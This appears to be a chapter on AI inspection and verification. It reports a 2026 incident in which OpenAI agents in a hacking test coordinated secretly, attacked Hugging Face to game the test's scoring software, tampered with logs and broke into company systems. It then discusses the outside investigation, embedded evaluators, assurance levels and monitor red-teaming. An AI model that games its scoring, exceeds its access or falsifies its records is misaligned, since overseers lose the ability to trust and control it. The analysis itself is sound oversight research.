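Governments could begin testing before they agree on any rules. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and "red teaming", in which specialists try to defeat a device so that its designers can fix the faults. The designers of the traffic gateway think one cluster server, one gateway and one verification server would be enough for a representative small trial. If the trial used an open-weight model and invented requests, American and Chinese specialists could attack each other's equipment without putting any company's secrets at risk.

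## Outside investigators inside an AI developer

Until such devices exist, an outsider who wants to know what happened inside a frontier developer has to go in, read its records and talk to its staff. In the summer of 2026, three researchers did this at OpenAI. They came from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their investigation is the closest thing yet to an inspection of a frontier developer.

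The outside investigators were looking into the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, using tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mostly to a research model that it used only internally.

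### Six days on the premises

OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and set its limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden anything or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

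OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that its agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's inquiry and planned remedies. A foreign government would probably ask about these first.

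The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company provided a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

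The extra time improved the findings. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that assigned much of the work. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts.

The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They requested data, and the company provided it.

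They did test whether the data was complete, by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Inspectors could use the same method elsewhere. But OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, and a company that wanted to hide an agent could remove both its messages and its transcript.

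Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had coordinated large projects to fool the scoring software, and that these projects led to the attack. At least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The investigators found no sign that an agent had succeeded in erasing evidence, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Inspectors who rely on a developer's logs would therefore have to consider tampering by the models as well as by the company.

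The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They noticed no lies from the model, but its analyses often reflected the viewpoint of the agents being studied, and the investigators were not confident they would have caught deliberate deception. A foreign inspector would need analysis software from someone other than the company under inspection.

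OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and to state whether the company had removed anything important. OpenAI let them publish only 30 unedited passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say no redaction affected their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that while editing they considered whether a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, but an inspector with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh that risk.

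The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises a fuller kind of investigation that METR had proposed in July. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause, which METR expects to take weeks or months. They would also look for a wider pattern, which the August inquiry did not cover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

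### Evaluators who stay

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these.

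Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier given METR, an outside group, access to some unreleased models and other non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. The warning was useful, but it did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face four months later.

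Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted several groups on different terms:

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Staff or duration | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, incidents and company practices | Six people | Close to an employee's; no approval needed to publish |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Early stage | Narrow; approval needed to publish |
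| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Model evaluations and attempts to break safeguards | Early stage | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Selected models and records; may explain its limits publicly |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments | Depends on the assessment |
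| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | On-site review; public findings |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Not published | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company hardware and office space but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Inspectors from another country would need at least this right to dispute redactions, because their government could not otherwise tell whether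 a redaction hid a trade secret or a violation.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. The programme also helps fulfil the company's promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord. Critics say it falls short of what Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replies that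 assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the access does not match Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an assessor who can talk only to approved staff will have trouble discovering what the company has not thought to mention. In the August inquiry, several researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, a period from which the investigators had no transcripts.

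Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, interviews are less useful if employees fear losing their jobs.

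The companies also choose their evaluators and in some cases pay them. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when it became an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

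METR's work shows that outsiders given access can still report unwelcome findings. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported similar results from OpenAI, according to METR. A foreign government would learn more from this kind of test than from a written description of the safeguards, but a detailed report would also reveal how to defeat them.

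### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels in 2026 to show how far others can rely on an audit of a developer. At level 1, the auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them. At levels 2 and 3, they get progressively deeper access and take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

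Brundage and colleagues do not consider level 4 feasible yet. The auditors would have to rule out forged logs, a second set of records, and a model running at a site they did not know about. The technology for this, such as independent records of what chips have computed, is still limited to designs and small experiments. Auditors would also need the authority and staff to keep checking after the first visit.

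The August inquiry was closest to level 1, because it was short and relied on data that OpenAI had selected. An embedded team could reach a higher level if it stayed long enough and could choose its own records. Rival states would want something close to level 4, since a government might help a company deceive the other side's inspectors. A level 2 audit could still give them inconsistencies to investigate, but it would be poor evidence that a state had no secret project.

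### When the inspector works for another government

OpenAI could invite METR without the US government's permission. An inspector who worked for the Chinese government would need that permission, and the US government's first concern would be who the inspector was. A security clearance would not resolve this concern, because the United States grants clearances to people it has investigated and can prosecute. Nuclear and chemical inspections use a simpler method, which lets the host reject individual inspectors in advance. AI inspectors could be screened the same way, although every rejection would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

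Espionage is a greater danger at an AI developer than at a missile base. An inspector could not memorise a model's weights, but might remember a training method after reading a page of code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An American court could enforce such terms against an American evaluator, but would have little power over a Chinese inspector who returned home to work for DeepSeek.

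Attackers could also steal information from the inspectors' employer. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed the organisation's systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An inspectorate with notes on developers in several countries would attract more capable attackers.

Some of the evidence that inspectors need is itself a trade secret. Suppose they want to check from a developer's records that a training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For a standard language model, they can estimate the total as

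operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training data

If inspectors confirm that training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations and learn that the data contained 17 trillion tokens, they can work out that the model uses about a trillion weights for each token. Developers often keep that number secret. A trusted computer could do the calculation and report only whether the run was under the limit, but inspectors investigating an accident could not know in advance which facts they would need. Anthropic does not share the model's design with METR, even though both are American.

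The host government can refuse an inspection by denying a visa, declaring part of a site secret, or forbidding the company to cooperate. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export that requires a licence. China's counter-espionage law covers documents and data that affect national security, so an engineer who answered an American inspector's questions without official protection could face prosecution. An inspection agreement would have to override these rules during a visit, and it should specify what happens after a refusal. As under managed access, it could require a state that refuses to offer other evidence, such as records, interviews, or a visit by a different team within a few days.

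### Can inspectors check research?

Most proposals for inspection concern models and chips, but a state could keep to a limit on training and still make its models more dangerous by finding better methods. The MIRI draft treaty therefore also restricts some research. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions or make them easier to enforce. He leaves open what an agreement should ban. The likely candidates are work on general AI capabilities, possibly the design of better AI chips, and methods that would help people evade inspection, such as training a model across many sites.

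| Target | Main methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Small experiments leave few physical traces |
| Known developers | Resident auditors, automated review of code, research plans and records | Inspectors must know that the company has shown them everything |
| Declared chips | Review of training code, data and users' requests | Users can disguise their work or use undeclared chips |
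| Spread of capable models and methods | Security for weights and algorithms; limits on models that can do AI research | Tests cannot yet set an upper limit on what a model can do |

The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who worked at an AI developer every day would learn how it normally operates and might notice if a group of engineers disappeared from ordinary projects. Companies could also keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs for inspectors to request. Scher expects companies to accept record-keeping more readily than a resident auditor, though it gives weaker evidence.

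An automated reviewer could read all of a developer's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found banned research. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The reviewer could also make mistakes. The analysis agents in the August inquiry made errors that the investigators took some time to catch.

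Interviews require no new technology. Scher suggests that an interviewed researcher's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from a foreign interrogator but discourage a confession if the government had ordered the banned work. Several people would find it harder than one to keep a false story consistent, so two interviewers could instead question several people separately about the same project and compare the details with the records.

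Scher's example for rewarding whistleblowers is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Money alone would not be enough for someone who exposes a secret government project, so he also suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family. A host government would almost certainly call such a person a traitor, but it might still let employees report to an international body if its rivals' employees had the same protection.

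Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated checks are the best way to monitor known developers. He is less sure how to define some of the banned work. Better training data can make a model more capable, but a rule on training data might have to specify how much AI-written text is allowed, which model may write it, and on what subjects. A developer that registers a research plan in advance may also not know what the research will lead to.

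The basic objection is that inspectors cannot observe a researcher thinking of a better algorithm, and the researcher can then test it on a small machine. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Eight heavily used H100s could perform that many operations in under four days, and a cluster of that size is below even the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16.

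Scher replies that many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefit of several important innovations depends on scale. A secret project would therefore eventually need a large cluster to turn a good idea into a frontier model. If it used a declared cluster, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. The project would also need skilled people, of whom Scher thinks there are perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and they would probably keep notes. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

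This reply is fairly convincing for a national project that wants a frontier model quickly, but less so for a small group willing to spend years developing methods. It also depends on human researchers remaining necessary. If AI systems do most of the research, a government could replace hundreds of potential whistleblowers with copies of a model in a hidden data centre. Scher accepts that such data centres are the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or watch political opponents. An agreement that covered only safety tests and accidents would avoid most of these risks, because its inspectors would have no reason to monitor every researcher's work.

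### A neutral inspectorate

Several proposals would have an international body carry out the inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions Belfield's agency and four institutional models that have precedents in existing organisations. Scher gives the example of a technical body with staff from some of the participating countries. Under his proposal, an international judge appointed with the host's consent would approve search warrants.

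The inspectorate's main advantage is that it can examine secrets and report only whether a state is complying, a benefit Coe and Vaynman see in any third party. It could also compare what it learned in both countries, which neither national team could do.

But inspectors have nationalities and future careers even when they work for an international body. Many of the people who understand frontier models are American or Chinese, and including them on a team would worry one host or the other. The body would also need its own money, since a developer that pays its inspectors can threaten to stop. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which suggests that private donors could support a small inspectorate, but governments would probably still have to fund it because Beijing would be suspicious of American donors.

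National teams have a stronger motive than an international body to find violations, and their own governments are more likely to believe them. An international body might hesitate to accuse a powerful member. States could reduce this problem by giving the body their own intelligence and requiring it to explain in writing why it had or had not acted on a tip. States would still use satellites and informants to look for undeclared sites, which the body might never hear about on its own.

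The best arrangement probably depends on what the inspectors need to see. National teams could count chips, which exposes few secrets. For code, internal records and interviews, a mixed team under an international body would be safer, with at least one American and one Chinese member, and a leader from a third country. The host would propose redactions, the leader would decide whether they were justified, and the report would list any disagreement.

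Such a team could start by investigating accidents, since a government that receives an explanation through the incident channel cannot easily check it. After a break-in by an American AI agent, the United States might want to let in a few outsiders for a week to confirm its account, much as OpenAI did in July.
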